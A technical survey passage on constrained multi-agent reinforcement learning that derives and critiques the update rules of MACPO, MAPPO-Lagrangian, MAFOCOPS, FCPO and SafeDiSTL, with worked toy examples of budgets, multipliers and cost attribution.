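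The other drawback is smaller steps, which in the example matter only near the budget. Once agent 2 has slack of more than about 0.0019, the reward penalty restricts agent 1 more than the corrected cost constraint does. Closer to the budget, the linear term dominates and the bound becomes fairly accurate. A second corrected update would bring $p$ within about 0.000002 of the truly safe limit.

An algorithm would need a very precise estimate of the current cost to use such a narrow margin, though. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005, the size of the slack in the example, would take about 800,000 runs of this two-decision game. Like the single-agent bounds, the corrected theorem establishes which quantities to constrain, but its certified steps are too small to use directly.

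The correction also doesn't ensure that the team finds a good policy. With $k = 0$, $p = q = 0.5$ and a budget of exactly 0.225, agent 1 can't enter more often without exceeding agent 2's budget. Agent 2 could make room by being careful, but this wouldn't raise the reward directly, and the KL penalty discourages any change that doesn't. Both agents therefore keep their policies forever, with a return of 0.5. If agent 2 were always careful, agent 1 could always enter, for a return of 1 and no cost. MACPO's original procedure gets stuck at the same point. To escape, agent 2 would need an incentive to reduce its cost before it exceeds its budget.

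## Solving the constrained update: projected steps, multipliers and closed forms

MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAFOCOPS all train neural-network policies with the per-agent surrogate cost, but they enforce the budget differently. MACPO checks the predicted cost against the budget in every update. MAPPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost and raises the penalty weight while an agent is over budget. MAFOCOPS derives a formula for the best new policy and trains a network to match it.

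The papers use clashing symbols. Here $\lambda$ is always a Lagrange multiplier on cost, in other words a price, and $\tau$ is the multiplier on the KL limit. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in advantage estimation.)

### MACPO: a small problem inside a trust region

Take an agent with one cost, and let $\mathbf{x}$ be the change in its network's parameters. Gu and colleagues replace the reward and cost surrogates with linear approximations and the average KL divergence with a quadratic one. The agent's update is then

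$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\ \mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{x} \quad\text{subject to}\quad e + \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{x} \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbf{x}^\top H\,\mathbf{x} \le \delta.$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, $e$ is the agent's current cost minus its budget, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within budget, and the second keeps the step inside the trust region.

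The network may have thousands of parameters, but the dual of this problem has only two unknowns, the multipliers $\tau$ and $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\tau,\lambda\ge0}\ \frac{1}{2\tau}\big(S_{gg} - 2\lambda S_{gb} + \lambda^2 S_{bb}\big) + \tau\delta - \lambda e,$$

where $S_{gg} = \mathbf{g}^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{g}$, $S_{gb} = \mathbf{g}^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{b}$ and $S_{bb} = \mathbf{b}^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{b}$. Given the two multipliers, the step is

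$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{1}{\tau} H^{-1}(\mathbf{g} - \lambda\mathbf{b}).$$

If the best step for reward alone already meets the budget, then $\lambda = 0$ and $\tau = \sqrt{S_{gg}/2\delta}$. Otherwise, as long as some step meets both constraints,

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{S_{gg} - S_{gb}^2/S_{bb}}{2\delta - e^2/S_{bb}}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{S_{gb} + \tau e}{S_{bb}}.$$

The algorithm doesn't have to invert $H$, which would have 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters. The conjugate gradient method finds the vectors it needs from products of $H$ with other vectors. (Gu and colleagues' printed dual has $\tau\delta/2$ where the constraint as they state it gives $\tau\delta$. Solving the printed version produces steps that use only half of the KL divergence allowed.)

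The largest reduction in predicted cost that fits inside the trust region is $\sqrt{2\delta S_{bb}}$. If the agent is over budget by more than that, no feasible step exists, and MACPO takes a recovery step that lowers cost as fast as possible and ignores reward:

$$\mathbf{x} = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{S_{bb}}}\;H^{-1}\mathbf{b}.$$

An example with two parameters shows all the possibilities. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $2\delta = 1$, so the agent may take any step of length 1 or less. Let $\mathbf{g} = (3, 4)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (1, 0)$.

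| Cost minus budget | Price $\lambda$ | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | +5 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 3 | (0, 1) | +4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | (−0.5, 0.87) | +1.96 | −0.5 |
| 1.2 | none | (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 |

In the first row, the agent has enough slack to follow the reward gradient. At the budget, it removes the part of the step that would raise cost. When it is 0.5 over budget, it gives up more reward to return to the budget. The last row is a recovery step, which leaves the agent 0.2 over budget and lowers the reward.

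Because the update relies on approximations, MACPO finishes with a backtracking line search. It tries the full step, then progressively shorter ones, until the reward surrogate improves and the predicted cost is within budget on the recorded data. The search is needed even in the two-agent game from earlier sections. If agent 1's only parameter is its probability of entering, $p$, starting at 0.5, the quadratic approximation with $\delta = 0.01$ allows $p$ to rise by 0.224. The actual average KL divergence of that step is about 0.0112, which slightly exceeds $\delta$, so the step is too long.

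### What MACPO's approximations give up

The practical algorithm differs from the theoretical procedure in several ways that matter for the guarantees:

| Theoretical procedure | Practical MACPO | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the largest KL divergence over all states | Limits the average over recorded states | Behaviour in rarely visited states can change a lot |
| Adds a KL penalty to each predicted cost | Adds no penalty | The true cost can exceed the budget even when the predicted cost meets it |
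| Shrinks an agent's KL limit when other agents have little slack | Uses a fixed $\delta$ | An agent takes equally long steps however close the others are to their budgets |
| Uses exact surrogates | Uses gradients estimated from samples | The line search can catch errors of linearisation but not errors in the advantages |
| Never accepts a fall in return | Takes recovery steps | The return can fall |

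Gu and colleagues argue that the small trust region makes a feasible policy easy to recover. This depends on whether the agent that is over budget can lower its cost by changing its own policy. They also give the recovery formula only for agents with a single constraint, so it doesn't cover an agent that is over two budgets and might have to raise one cost to lower the other.

In the two-agent game, the looser rules raise the return but let agent 2 exceed its budget along the way. The theoretical procedure never leaves the deadlock at $p = q = 0.5$ from the previous section (with $k = 0$ and a budget of 0.225). Practical MACPO does, because agent 1's update ignores agent 2's cost. Agent 1 first raises $p$ to about 0.71, which raises agent 2's cost to 0.32. Agent 2 then lowers $q$, its probability of acting riskily, but each of its updates uses data from before agent 1's latest step, so it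 stays over budget until agent 1 enters every time. The agents end at $p = 1$ and $q = 0.25$, with agent 2 back at its budget and twice the original return.

If careful behaviour has almost as high a cost as risky behaviour ($k = 0.98$) and the budget is 0.446, agent 1 again ends up entering every time. Agent 2 takes recovery steps until it is always careful, but its cost is still 0.882. Later updates don't correct this, because only agent 1 could lower the cost and it has no constraint.

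### MAPPO-Lagrangian: paying for cost

MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids second derivatives. It moves the budget into the objective, which becomes the reward minus a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. If a policy is over budget, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its objective arbitrarily low. If a policy is within budget, its objective is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the reward. The policy with the highest objective under the worst-case $\lambda$ is therefore the best feasible policy.

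To apply this to one agent, Gu and colleagues subtract priced cost advantages from the reward advantage and put the result into PPO's clipped objective:

$$M^{(\lambda)} = M - \sum_j \lambda_j \hat{A}_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r\,M^{(\lambda)},\ \operatorname{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,M^{(\lambda)}\big)\Big].$$

$M$ is the reward advantage multiplied by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated, $\hat{A}_j$ is the estimated advantage for the agent's $j$-th cost, and $r$ is the agent's own probability ratio. If an action has high reward and high cost, its advantage after the cost penalty can be near zero, so the agent has little reason to change how often it takes the action. Clipping limits how far the objective rewards a change in the policy, but only the multipliers can enforce the cost budget.

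The published pseudocode processes each agent like this:

- Start from the agent's current policy and set all of its multipliers to zero.
- Form the priced advantages.
- Take a gradient step on the clipped objective.
- Estimate how far the new policy is over budget, and raise or lower each multiplier accordingly.
- Repeat the gradient and multiplier steps a fixed number of times, then go on to the next agent.

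The multiplier update is

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_j + \alpha_\lambda\big[(1-\gamma)\,e_j + \operatorname{mean}(r\hat{A}_j)\big]\Big),$$

where $\alpha_\lambda$ is a step size and $e_j$ is the current cost minus the budget. The second term in the bracket is the surrogate cost on a per-step scale, so the price responds to the predicted cost of the new policy as well as to the measured cost of the old one. (The printed version sums this term over an episode instead of averaging it, which gives it far more weight than $e_j$ in long episodes.)

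As written, the pseudocode never penalizes the agent for cost, because it computes the penalized advantages only once, before the loop begins, when every multiplier is zero. Gu and colleagues report that costs fell in their tests, so their implementation presumably recomputes the advantages after each change in the multipliers.

Even with that correction, restarting the multipliers at zero in every iteration weakens enforcement, because cost has no effect on the first gradient step. With the five steps that Gu and colleagues used, the multipliers can grow over only four updates before the last gradient step, and they are then reset for the next iteration.

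Consider a one-step problem in which an agent chooses between two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the careful action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost budget is 0.2. The agent should choose the risky action less often only if the multiplier exceeds 1. Its expected cost can exceed the budget by at most 0.8, so with $\alpha_\lambda = 0.1$ the multiplier in the last of the five gradient steps is at most $4 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. Every step therefore makes the risky action more likely, and this repeats in every later iteration because the algorithm resets the multiplier. If the algorithm kept the multiplier between iterations, an agent that started with a 90% chance of taking the risky action would face a multiplier above 1 during the third iteration.

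A larger step size $\alpha_\lambda$ reduces the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the agent is over budget by $v$, and $v$ hardly changes within an iteration. Over the five steps, the multiplier takes the values $0, \alpha_\lambda v, \dots, 4\alpha_\lambda v$, which average $2\alpha_\lambda v$. The policy stops drifting when this average reaches 1, at $v = 1/(2\alpha_\lambda)$. The agent therefore settles about 0.5 over budget with $\alpha_\lambda = 1$, and about 0.05 over with $\alpha_\lambda = 10$. The overshoot persists because the multiplier would stay at zero for an agent exactly at its budget, so the agent would start taking more risks again.

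Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five steps may be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly early in training, and suggest taking more. In this example, 20 steps with $\alpha_\lambda = 1$ would reduce the overshoot from 0.5 to about 0.1. Carrying the multiplier over from one iteration to the next, as *SafeDiSTL* does with its single team multiplier, would remove the cause of the overshoot.

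The estimate of $e_j$ is another weak point. The pseudocode averages the predicted cost value over all recorded states, whereas the true cost is the value at the start of an episode. In the two-agent game with $p = q = 0.5$ and $k = 0$, the true cost is 0.225, but the average value over the states that agents visit before the episode ends is about 0.317. With a budget of 0.25, agent 2 would be penalized for cost even though its true cost is within budget. The two quantities are closer in long tasks where little changes.

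### MAFOCOPS: a formula first, then a network

Zhao and colleagues object to MACPO's approximations because they often make an update infeasible. The algorithm then has to backtrack or recover, which wastes data. MAFOCOPS instead solves the constrained update without approximating the surrogates, by ignoring at first that the policy has to come from a network. If an agent could choose its action probabilities freely in every state, the best choice would be

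$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{Z(s)} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the agent's reward advantage given the new policies of the earlier agents, $A_C$ is its marginal cost advantage, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential comes from the KL limit. In each state, the agent maximises its average cost-penalised advantage minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. At the maximum, where the derivative is zero, the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{old}}$ equals the cost-penalised advantage divided by $\tau$, up to a constant.

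In the two-agent game, agent 2's cost advantages after entry are $+0.5$ for risky behaviour and $-0.5$ for careful behaviour, and its choice doesn't affect the reward. With a multiplier of 1 and $\tau = 0.5$, the formula reduces its probability of acting riskily from 0.5 to 0.12. With $\tau = 2$, the probability falls only to 0.38, because a larger $\tau$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

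The exact multipliers solve

$$\min_{\tau,\lambda\ge0}\ \tau\delta + \lambda(c - J_C) + \tau\,\mathbb{E}_s[\log Z(s)],$$

where $c - J_C$ is the agent's slack. Zhao and colleagues prove the formula for a feasible starting policy.

A network usually can't reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly, so the second stage minimises the average KL divergence from the network's policy $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi^*$. In each state the gradient is

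$$\nabla_\theta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{old}}) - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\big(\eta(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The algorithm can estimate this from recorded actions. $Z(s)$ no longer appears because it is the same for every action and the action probabilities add up to 1. To keep the new policy near the old one, the algorithm skips states where the KL divergence exceeds $\delta$ and stops the update when the average KL divergence exceeds $\delta$.

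Solving for the multipliers would still require $Z(s)$, which can be expensive to compute when there are many possible actions. Zhao and colleagues therefore fix $\tau$ by trial and error and adjust only the price. The derivative of the dual with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$c - J_C - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}},\,a\sim\pi^*}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

They set the last term to zero, on the grounds that $\pi^*$ is close to the old policy, under which the average advantage is zero. This gives the update

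$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{proj}_{[0,\lambda_{\max}]}\big[\lambda - \alpha(c - J_C)\big].$$

The simplified rule drops the surrogate cost of the proposed policy, so the multiplier responds only to cost the agents have already incurred. Suppose agent 2 has a cost of 0.225 and a budget of 0.245, and would increase its reward by raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The surrogate predicts that this would raise its cost by 0.045, so the full derivative is $0.020 - 0.045 = -0.025$ and the multiplier should go up. The simplified rule uses only the slack of 0.020, so it lowers the multiplier and raises it only after a measured violation.

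The practical algorithm is also closer to MAPPO-Lagrangian than one would expect from its derivation. With $\tau$ fixed, the projection gradient is the same as the gradient for maximising the reward surrogate minus $\lambda$ times the cost surrogate, with a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence. MAFOCOPS is then a Lagrangian method with a KL penalty instead of clipping. It keeps $\lambda$ between iterations, so a lasting violation makes $\lambda$ rise until it reaches $\lambda_{\max}$.

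### Why prices can fail for independent agents

Multiplier methods have a good theoretical basis for a single agent because strong duality holds, meaning that the best achievable value under the constraints equals the optimal value of the dual problem over the multipliers. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that strong duality can fail for a team. Their constraints are lower limits on safety scores shared by the whole team, which are equivalent to upper limits on cost with the sign reversed.

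They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\mu(s, \mathbf{a})$, the normalised discounted frequency of each combination of state and joint action. The return and the safety scores are linear in $\mu$, and so are the conditions that make $\mu$ consistent with the environment. For one agent, the whole problem is a linear programme. When several agents choose independently, $\mu$ must also satisfy

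$$\mu(s, \mathbf{a})\,\mu(s) = \mu(s, a^m)\,\mu(s, \mathbf{a}^{-m})$$

for every agent $m$, state and joint action, where $\mathbf{a}^{-m}$ stands for the other agents' actions and each measure sums over whatever its arguments leave out. These equations are quadratic, and the policies that satisfy them don't form a convex set. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this kind.

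Without the safety constraints, agents lose nothing by choosing their actions independently, because some deterministic policy is optimal and agents that don't randomise have no random choices to coordinate. The same is true for any fixed multipliers, since moving the constraints into the objective makes the problem unconstrained. The optimal dual value is therefore the best value a team could achieve under the constraints if its members could coordinate their random choices. The duality gap is the difference between that value and the best that independent agents can achieve.

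In their main example, two agents each choose action 0 or 1 in a single state that repeats forever, with a discount factor of 0.5. The team earns 1 whenever the actions match. The first safety score is 1 when both agents choose 0, the second is 1 when both choose 1, and the discounted total of each must be at least 1/8. If the agents choose 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the problem is

$$\max_{p,q}\ 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2pq \ge \tfrac18, \quad 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge \tfrac18.$$

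A team with a shared random signal could choose 0 together one time in 16 and 1 together otherwise. Their actions would always match, giving a return of 2, and both constraints would hold. Independent agents must randomise to satisfy both constraints, so their actions sometimes differ. Their best return is $2/16 + 18/16 = 5/4$, at $p = q = 1/4$ or $p = q = 3/4$.

For prices $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the best response is for both agents to choose 0 every time or for both to choose 1 every time, and the priced objective is then

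$$2 + 2\max(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) - \tfrac18(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2).$$

This is lowest when both prices are zero, where it equals 2. The duality gap is $2 - 5/4 = 3/4$.

A primal-dual algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current multipliers and adjusting the multipliers. Suppose both multipliers start at zero and both agents choose 0. The second safety score is then 0, so its multiplier rises to $\beta/8$, where $\beta$ is the step size. Both agents then switch to 1. The first score drops to 0 and its multiplier rises to $\beta/8$, while the second score rises to 2 and its multiplier falls back to zero. Both agents return to 0, and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm produces here is infeasible, whatever the step size, even though each score averages 1 over time, far above the required minimum of 1/8.

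With $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, neither agent can gain by moving away from $p = q = 1/4$ alone, but the penalized objective increases if both raise their probabilities or both lower them. The best feasible policy is therefore a saddle point of this objective. Gradient steps on the policies and multipliers, however small, move the agents away from it after any disturbance that shifts both probabilities in the same direction. A rule that compares the scores with their limits before each step can keep the agents near this point.

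Chen and colleagues also show that, after enough iterations, the primal-dual algorithm's expected return is at least the best feasible return minus a small error. They claim a second bound, that the expected violation, weighted by the largest multipliers the algorithm allows, is at most about twice the duality gap. Their own example contradicts this second claim. The policy $p = q = 1/2$ exceeds both limits by 3/8, so their formula gives a largest multiplier of about 14.7. Every policy in the cycle falls short of one limit by 1/8, so the weighted violation is always 1.83, but twice the duality gap is only 1.5. In the proof, they derive an inequality for one fixed set of comparison multipliers and then choose a different set for each iteration. With a fixed set, the argument bounds only the shortfall of the *average* scores, which is zero in this example.

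### A method without prices, and where it fails

Chen and colleagues' alternative works on the constraints directly. At each iteration, if a safety score is below its limit by more than a tolerance, all the agents update their policies to raise that score. Otherwise, they update to raise the return. In either case, each agent multiplies its action probabilities by $\exp(\alpha Q^m(s, a^m))$, where $Q^m$ is the action value averaged over the other agents' current policies, and rescales them to add up to 1.

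This method avoids the duality gap but has an error of its own, because each agent evaluates its action separately. The advantage gap $\zeta$ is the largest difference, over all states, joint actions and policies, between the joint advantage and the sum of the agents' marginal advantages. When both cars go at the crossing from earlier, for example, the difference is $0.75 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.25$. With $M$ agents and $T$ iterations, the shortfall in return and the violation of each constraint are at most of order

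$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{T(1-\gamma)^5}} + \frac{\zeta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

with $\zeta$ taken from the reward for the return and from the safety scores for the constraints. The first term shrinks with more iterations, but the second doesn't. It disappears only if the action value is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the matching example, the advantage gap of each safety score is 1, so the theorem's settings include a tolerance of at least 8. The scores can't go below 0 and the limits are 1/8, so the algorithm would never detect a violation and would only maximise reward. To get a useful result, Chen and colleagues analyse the example separately with a slightly negative tolerance, $-6\alpha$, which makes the agents aim slightly above each limit.

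The method works with that setting. Starting from $p = q = 0.3$, both agents mostly choose 1, so reward updates make 0 even less likely. When the first safety score gets close to its limit, the agents start alternating between raising the score and raising the reward, and they settle near $p = q = 1/4$. For $\alpha = 0.001$, the theorem guarantees a feasible policy after about 51,000 iterations, but about 2,500 were enough in the simulations. The proof requires a starting point fairly close to the solution, and it doesn't show that the intermediate policies are feasible.

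A second example reverses the result. The team now earns 1 only if both agents choose 0. The only safety score is 1 whenever they match, and it must be at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. The primal-dual algorithm finds the best policy immediately, because with a multiplier of zero both agents choose 0, which also satisfies the constraint. The method without multipliers fails from any start with $p + q = 1$. The safety score is then $4p(1-p)$, which is at most 1, so the agents keep trying to raise it by moving towards the action that the other currently prefers. If $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, agent 1 moves towards 1 and agent 2 moves towards 0 by the same amount. Both end up choosing each action with equal probability, where neither can improve the score alone.

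This failure requires $p + q$ to equal exactly 1, so a small disturbance would end it. If $p + q$ were slightly above 1, the agents would go on to reach the best policy. If it were slightly below 1, they would mostly choose 1, which satisfies the constraint but earns almost no reward. With small steps they would stay around $p = q = 0.05$, because the safety updates would push them back whenever they began to choose 0 more often. Their return would then be about 0.006 instead of 2.

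### FCPO: a penalty that replaces the recovery step

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer another way to handle updates for which no feasible step exists. Their algorithm, FCPO, is for a single agent, although the paper appeared at a conference on multi-agent systems. It combines a trust region with a penalty on any predicted cost above the budget:

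$$\max_{\pi}\ L(\pi) - \sigma \sum_k \max\big(0,\ J_k + L_k(\pi) - c_k\big) \quad\text{subject to average KL} \le \delta.$$

Here $L$ is the reward surrogate, and $J_k$, $L_k$ and $c_k$ are the current value, surrogate and budget of the $k$-th cost. The penalized problem always has a solution because exceeding a budget is penalized rather than forbidden. The penalty is "exact", meaning that when a feasible step exists, a finite penalty coefficient $\sigma$ gives the same solution as the constrained problem. The coefficient must be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier in the constrained problem's solution.

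In the two-parameter example used for MACPO, the multiplier was 5.3 when the agent was over budget by 0.5. With $\sigma = 10$, FCPO's objective gives the same step as MACPO, but with $\sigma = 4$ the agent would remain 0.26 over budget. When the agent was over budget by 1.2, MACPO took a recovery step that lowered cost by 1 and reward by 3. With $\sigma = 10$, the penalty instead gives the step $(-0.87, 0.50)$, which lowers cost slightly less, by 0.87, but lowers reward by only 0.6.

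The guarantee is no stronger than before. Sun and colleagues bound each true cost by its budget, plus the overshoot term from constrained policy optimization (CPO), plus any excess the surrogate still predicts. They also prove that violations never increase, but only for a version with the full theoretical penalties on policy change, not for the practical algorithm.

FCPO solves the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits it into simpler updates of the policy, the slack in each constraint and the multipliers, and repeats them. The weight on cost then reflects the accumulated error, the current error and the latest change in the error, as in the PID controllers used to hold a temperature or speed steady. MAPPO-Lagrangian loses the accumulated part when it resets its multipliers.

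Sun and colleagues tested FCPO on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the final evaluation, its average cost was within the limit in six tasks, compared with four for CPO and three for each of the other baselines. It exceeded the limit in both goal-reaching tasks, with average costs of about 30 and 31. Changing $\sigma$ from 5 to 40 had little effect on reward. The evaluation used models trained with a single random seed, so it shows little about how much the results vary between training runs. In the results table, CPO and the penalty-based baseline P3O have identical means and standard deviations for both reward and cost on one task, which looks like a copying error.

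In a multi-agent version, each agent's update would need to penalize the predicted costs of all agents. If it penalized only the agent's own predicted cost, agent 1 in the two-agent game would still enter every time and impose costs on agent 2. With all agents' costs penalized, a large $\sigma$ would bring back the deadlock at $p = q = 0.5$. A smaller $\sigma$ could let agent 1 enter more often, which would push agent 2 over its budget and give it a reason to be careful.

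## When the whole team shares one cost

So far, every cost has belonged to one agent. But when three robots push a heavy package together and it hits an obstacle, their combined forces cause the collision, so it isn't obvious which robot should be assigned the cost. Such cases need the shared constraint mentioned earlier, with one cost $C(s, \mathbf{a})$ and one budget for the team. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used shared constraints of this kind two years before MACPO and handled them with Lagrange multipliers.

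With a shared cost, an agent can no longer raise a cost that is assigned only to another agent, as agent 1 could in the counterexample to MACPO's lemma. However, if each agent checks only its own surrogate against the budget, the check still omits the cross-agent term, which is now the other agents' simultaneous effect on the shared cost.

### Spending the same slack twice

Suppose the agents in the two-agent game share one cost. With $k = 0$ and $p = q = 0.5$, the cost is 0.225, so a budget of 0.27 leaves 0.045 of slack. The surrogate rises by 0.45 per unit of either probability, so each agent can raise its own by 0.1 and stay within budget if the other does not change. If both do so, the true cost becomes 0.324, which is 0.054 over budget. Of this excess, 0.009 is the surrogate's usual error, and the other 0.045 arises because both agents used the same slack. If $n$ agents each use all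 the slack, the joint surrogate exceeds the budget by about $n-1$ times the slack.

The corrected bound derived earlier prevents this because it accounts for the slack that earlier agents have used. It also takes less computation here, since ten agents with one shared cost need ten constraints per round of updates instead of 100.

IsCPO (information-sharing constrained policy optimization), which Okawa, Dan and colleagues published in 2023, takes a similar approach. As *SafeDiSTL* describes it, the agents update in random order and pass on optimisation information, so later agents account for how earlier updates affected the shared constraint. MACPO, by Gu and colleagues, also updates agents in random order, but its agents carry forward only the effect of earlier updates on the reward.

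Another option is to let one agent change at a time. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) solve a single-agent constrained problem for each agent, then update only the agent whose change brings the largest improvement. For small games with a fixed length, they prove that this converges to a Nash policy and that exploration stays safe. The team can still get stuck, as at any Nash equilibrium, when progress requires two agents to change together.

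### One cost advantage for every agent

Even if the agents track the slack correctly, each must work out from the team's total cost how to change its own behavior. The simplest method gives every agent the same joint cost advantage.

Suppose that only robot 1's choice affects whether the package hits the obstacle, and that robot 1 chooses wrongly half the time, at a cost of 1. The joint cost advantage is then $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and robot 2 receives the same value whatever it did. Because robot 2's choices don't affect the collisions, its penalties and credits cancel over many steps for each of its actions, so they introduce no bias.

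Robot 2's estimate of how its actions affect the shared cost is noisy. In a batch of 50 steps, with 25 of each action, the estimated difference in average cost between its two actions has a standard error of 0.14, although the true difference is zero. With a weight of 10 on cost, that error equals 1.4 units of reward, which could easily obscure what robot 2 should be learning about its task. If $n$ agents contribute equally and independently to the cost, each needs roughly $n$ times as much data to estimate its own contribution as it would if the others' contributions were fixed.

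The team can also deadlock. In the example that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam use to motivate *SafeDiSTL*, three robots are pushing a package to the right, towards an obstacle. To get around it, one robot has to push upwards while the other two keep pushing right. An equal penalty makes all three push less, so the package stops. The robots then have no new violations to learn from, and the reward draws them back towards the obstacle. Patel and Truong similarly say that global penalties often suppress exploration and make agents too cautious.

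One known remedy for the noise is to compare the joint action with what would have happened on average if only agent $i$ had acted differently:

$$A^i_{\text{cf}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_C(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q_C\big(s,(b,\mathbf{a}^{-i})\big).$$

This difference is zero for robot 2 at every step. Subtracting the term doesn't change the expected gradient, because the term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action. COMA, a 2018 method, uses the same comparison for rewards. The comparison requires a critic that can evaluate joint actions, including ones the agents never took.

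### How SafeDiSTL divides a violation

SafeDiSTL avoids the need for such a critic by differentiating a simulator. It starts from a specification in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. For the package, the requirement is that it always keeps a minimum distance from every obstacle. Let $g_j(s)$ be the distance to obstacle $j$ minus the required minimum. The robustness of an episode $\tau$ is its worst margin, and the violation score is how far that margin falls below zero:

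$$m(\tau) = \min_t \min_j g_j(s_{t+1}), \qquad C(\tau) = \max(0, -m(\tau)).$$

This gives one number per episode, so the next task is to spread it over time. Let $v_t = \max(0, -\min_j g_j(s_{t+1}))$ be the violation just after step $t$. The algorithm tracks the largest violation so far and charges only for increases in it:

$$h_t = \max(h_{t-1}, v_t), \qquad \Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t = C(\tau),$$

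with $h$ starting at zero. The budget therefore limits the expected depth of the worst violation. A breach of 4 cm costs the same whether it lasts for one step or a hundred, and later breaches of up to 4 cm are free.

To divide each increment among the agents, the algorithm measures how strongly each agent's action at that step influences the whole episode's robustness:

$$z^i_t = \left\| \frac{\partial(-\tilde m(\tau))}{\partial a^i_t} \right\|_2, \qquad w^i_t = \frac{z^i_t}{\sum_l z^l_t}, \qquad \tilde c^i_t = n\,\Delta_t\, w^i_t.$$

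The derivative runs through the simulated dynamics from the action to all later states, with the other recorded actions held fixed. It uses a smooth version of the robustness,

$$\tilde m(\tau) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{t,j}\exp\big(-\beta\, g_j(s_{t+1})\big),$$

because the exact minimum depends on a single moment and a single obstacle. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the exact minimum. If no agent has any measurable influence, they all get equal shares. The shares $w^i_t$ add up to 1, so the attributed costs $\tilde c^i_t$ average to $\Delta_t$ at every step.

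Here is a made-up episode with three robots and five steps, in centimetres:

| Step | Margin | Worst violation so far | Increment | Shares of robots 1, 2, 3 | Attributed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | not needed | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 |
| 3 | −4 | 4 | 3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5, 2.25, 2.25 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 | 0 | not needed | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 |
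| Total | | | 5 | | 7.05, 3.9, 4.05 |

The totals average to 5, the violation score of the episode. With equal shares, every robot would have a cost of 5.

The rest is close to MAPPO with a Lagrange multiplier. A cost critic predicts each agent's remaining attributed cost, and a second critic predicts the team average, which keeps the individual predictions consistent. Both critics take the worst violation so far as an input, because future costs from the same position can depend on what has already happened. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) identifies this dependence on history as a general drawback of earlier methods based on Signal Temporal Logic. PPO's clipped objective then uses each agent's advantage, which is the shared reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the agent's own attributed cost advantage.

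The multiplier ignores the shares. With $\bar C$ as the average violation score over recent episodes and $c$ as the budget, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\Big(\lambda + \alpha_\lambda\,\frac{\bar C - c}{c},\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\Big).$$

A mistake in the shares can therefore send the agents in the wrong direction, but it can't hide a violation from the multiplier.

### What the division distorts

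Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost doesn't make the resulting gradient unbiased. The error can be large enough to reverse an agent's incentive. Suppose two robots share a one-step cost $a^1 + \sqrt{a^2}$, with $a^1 = 1$. If robot 2 raises $a^2$ from 1 to 4, the team's cost rises from 2 to 3. But robot 2's marginal influence falls as $a^2$ grows, so its share drops from 1/3 to 1/5 and its attributed cost falls from 1.33 to 1.2. Robot 1's attributed cost rises from 2.67 to 4.8, even though its action hasn't changed.

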